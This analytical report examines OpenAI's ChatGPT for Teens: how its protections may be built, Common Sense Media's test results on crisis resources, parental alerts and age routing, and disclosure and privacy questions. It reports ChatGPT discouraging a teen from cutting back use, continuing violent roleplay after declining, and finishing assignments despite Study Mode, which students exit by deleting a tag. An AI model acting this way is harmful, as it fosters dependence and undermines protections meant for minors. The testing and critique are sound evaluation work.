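OpenAI has not disclosed how it produces the difference in behavior. Its launch announcement mentions only "age-appropriate model protections and product interventions". *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) calls the product a separate version of the chatbot, but Common Sense Media describes it as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features, and says it is not a separate model.

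That description is probably right, although Common Sense Media doesn't explain how it knows. Some differences are plainly settings. For example, OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* lists safe search as on by default for teenagers in the company's browser. OpenAI has given outside developers teen policies written as prompts for a filtering model. This shows that the company considers the method workable, but not that ChatGPT uses it. OpenAI may also have trained the shared model to follow the under-18 rules whenever a prompt identifies the user as a teenager.

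An auditor would want to know which method OpenAI used, because each fails differently. OpenAI could rewrite a prompt in an afternoon, and earlier test results would no longer describe the product. A filter can block a reply but can't make it warmer or add a hotline number. If OpenAI trained the teen behavior into the shared model, an update meant for adults could change that behavior.

### What outside testers found

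Common Sense Media was already testing ChatGPT on accounts registered to teenagers when OpenAI announced the new version. It ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between July 13 and August 17 and the rest between August 25 and September 28, after confirming that its accounts had the teen features. It used many of the same prompts in both periods.

Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to those 201.

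| The response... | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Did at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

If each prompt got one response in each period, the drop in hotlines is about 20 responses, more than chance would normally produce. The drop in resources of any kind is about 6, which could easily be due to chance. Common Sense Media's standard was 95%, and ChatGPT fell short of it in both periods.

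The averages hide large shifts. On prompts about depression, the share of responses that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, while on prompts about drugs it rose from 4% to 58%. For suicide and self-harm it fell from 88% to 77%, although the share that offered some resource stayed at 88%. ChatGPT also offered crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, none of which needed them. Questions that check whether someone is safe nearly vanished. Before the launch, almost every response to the 201 prompts contained a question, and afterward only 13% did. Responses also became about half as long, but their reading level rose from 8th grade to roughly 10th grade.

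ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay and generally did not provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. The clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound.

The rules about friendship seem to have had very little effect. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied "You don't have to stop talking to me", as it had before the launch. It also continued some violent roleplay scenes just after declining to. The reminder about Study Mode appeared in 91% of the 80 homework runs, but ChatGPT completed the assignment in every run, compared with about 80% before the launch. Students could also leave Study Hours by deleting a tag from their message.

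Alerts to parents were unreliable. Testers set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour without triggering an alert. Longer tests, which ran for weeks, produced four alerts. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch came within an hour of testing on the topic.

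OpenAI disputes much of this. It told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than the three hours OpenAI specified. OpenAI also said that it deliberately lets students leave Study Mode, and that its own larger dataset showed more hotline information reaching under-18 users during the period. It did not give figures that would allow a comparison. The total number of hotline displays could also have risen while the rate per crisis fell, if more teenagers mentioned a crisis or if ChatGPT showed hotlines when nobody needed them.

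ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI. Common Sense Media's web page for the assessment, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, discloses industry funding and says the organization keeps full control of its results. The money gives it no obvious motive for such a harsh verdict. The assessment's main weaknesses are technical. Common Sense Media did not measure how closely its scorers agreed, and it tested only from the San Francisco area.

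### Separating routing from behavior

To test routing, the testers registered accounts as 19-year-olds and then acted like young teenagers. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts on puberty, locker combinations and middle school homework, and eventually said outright that they were 13. The router moved none of the accounts to the teen version. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, quotes a reply that began "At 13", so the model had used the stated age even though the router left the account on the adult version.

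OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks because the system deliberately requires several signals, and that users get some weaker protections in the meantime. The test lasted only seven days, so it can't refute that. Adults acting as teenagers on new accounts also can't fully imitate a real teenager's habits. But in December 2025, OpenAI said it would default to the under-18 version whenever it was unsure of someone's age. Leaving a user in the adult version for a week after they repeatedly said they were 13 is hard to reconcile with that policy.

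Requiring several signals makes sense when a claim would give the user privileges, as when a lay user claims to be a clinician. Few adults gain anything by claiming to be 13, and those who do it as a joke or in a story can appeal with a selfie. The router could safely give more weight to a user's claim to be 13.

| Finding | Likely source | What limits the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts registered as 19 stayed in the adult version | Routing | The test ran for seven days, and OpenAI allows two weeks |
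| Fewer hotlines and safety questions | Teen settings or the shared model | OpenAI may have updated the model between the two periods |
| Friendly talk and violent roleplay that break the teen rules | Teen behavior | Common Sense Media gives examples but few rates |
| No alerts from new accounts | The alert system | Some accounts had been linked for less than three hours |
| Easy exits from Study Hours | Product design | OpenAI says it intended this |

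Misrouting can't explain the failures in the second and third rows, because those accounts were registered to teenagers. The cause of the drop in hotlines is still uncertain. Both sets of tests used teen accounts, which already had some protections before August, so the assessment compares an older teen version with a newer one. Running the same 201 prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped identify the cause. The new teen settings would be the likely cause if hotlines had held steady on adult accounts, but a ten-point drop there too would suggest a change to the shared model.

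Tests with the same adult accounts would also have shown whether teenagers are better off with the teen version than with the ordinary one, which is a more basic question. OpenAI could settle this by letting an auditor choose the version for each request, so that the router would not affect the results.

### What users should be told

Users should be able to find out which version they have, why they were given it, how it differs from the others, and how to change it or object. OpenAI does part of this. It shows an age category in each account's settings and notifies people it moves to the teen version. It doesn't tell them which signals led to the decision, so an adult who disagrees can only prove their age.

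Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said in an interview for *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) that the new version didn't act very differently from the old one and that parents wouldn't be able to tell. If a reply mentions their child's age, a parent may assume that the teen protections are on even when the account is still in the adult version. If the system has wrongly classed a child as an adult, the parent can't correct it, because only the teenager can complete the verification, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*.

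Disclosures also have to be true on the day people read them. OpenAI announced alerts about eating disorders on August 18 but didn't turn them on until September 10. For those three weeks, a parent could have taken the lack of an alert as a sign that their child was fine.

Some details are better kept from the public. If OpenAI published the exact weight of late-night use in its age estimate, some 15-year-olds would change their habits to pass as adults. OpenAI could give such details to an auditor in confidence and publish the error rates, which wouldn't help anyone evade the system.

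The health company has less to hide. It could tell a nurse: "You are getting the version for clinicians because your account lists nursing as your profession. It gives full dosing tables and fewer reminders." A button beside the notice could switch her to the lay version. Where the company withholds something for safety, it doesn't have to offer a button, but it should still say that it is withholding something. OpenAI makes a similar promise to flag content it leaves out of local versions for legal reasons.

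### The privacy cost of inference

To find the teenagers among its users, OpenAI has to examine the habits of adults too. Adults who don't want this can verify their age, but they have to show their face or an identity document to another company, and not every account has this option. In some places the law requires age verification, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* gives Italy as an example.

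Common Sense Media found that OpenAI trains its models on teenagers' conversations by default, just as it does with adults'. The company therefore uses a person's estimated age to decide what they may see, but not to collect less data from them.

How much harm an inference can do depends on what it is about. Few nurses would mind if the health assistant guessed their profession from their vocabulary. A guess about a user's religion or pregnancy could do serious harm if it leaked, even if it was wrong, and users can't correct a guess they don't know about.

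Audit records increase the risk, because a log of which version answered each request is also a list of users the company believes are clinicians or teenagers. The company can store version numbers separately from names, delete the router's raw signals after a short period, and estimate error rates from volunteers who state their group for that purpose. It can also avoid some inferences, for example by offering the switch for dosage detail instead of guessing users' professions.
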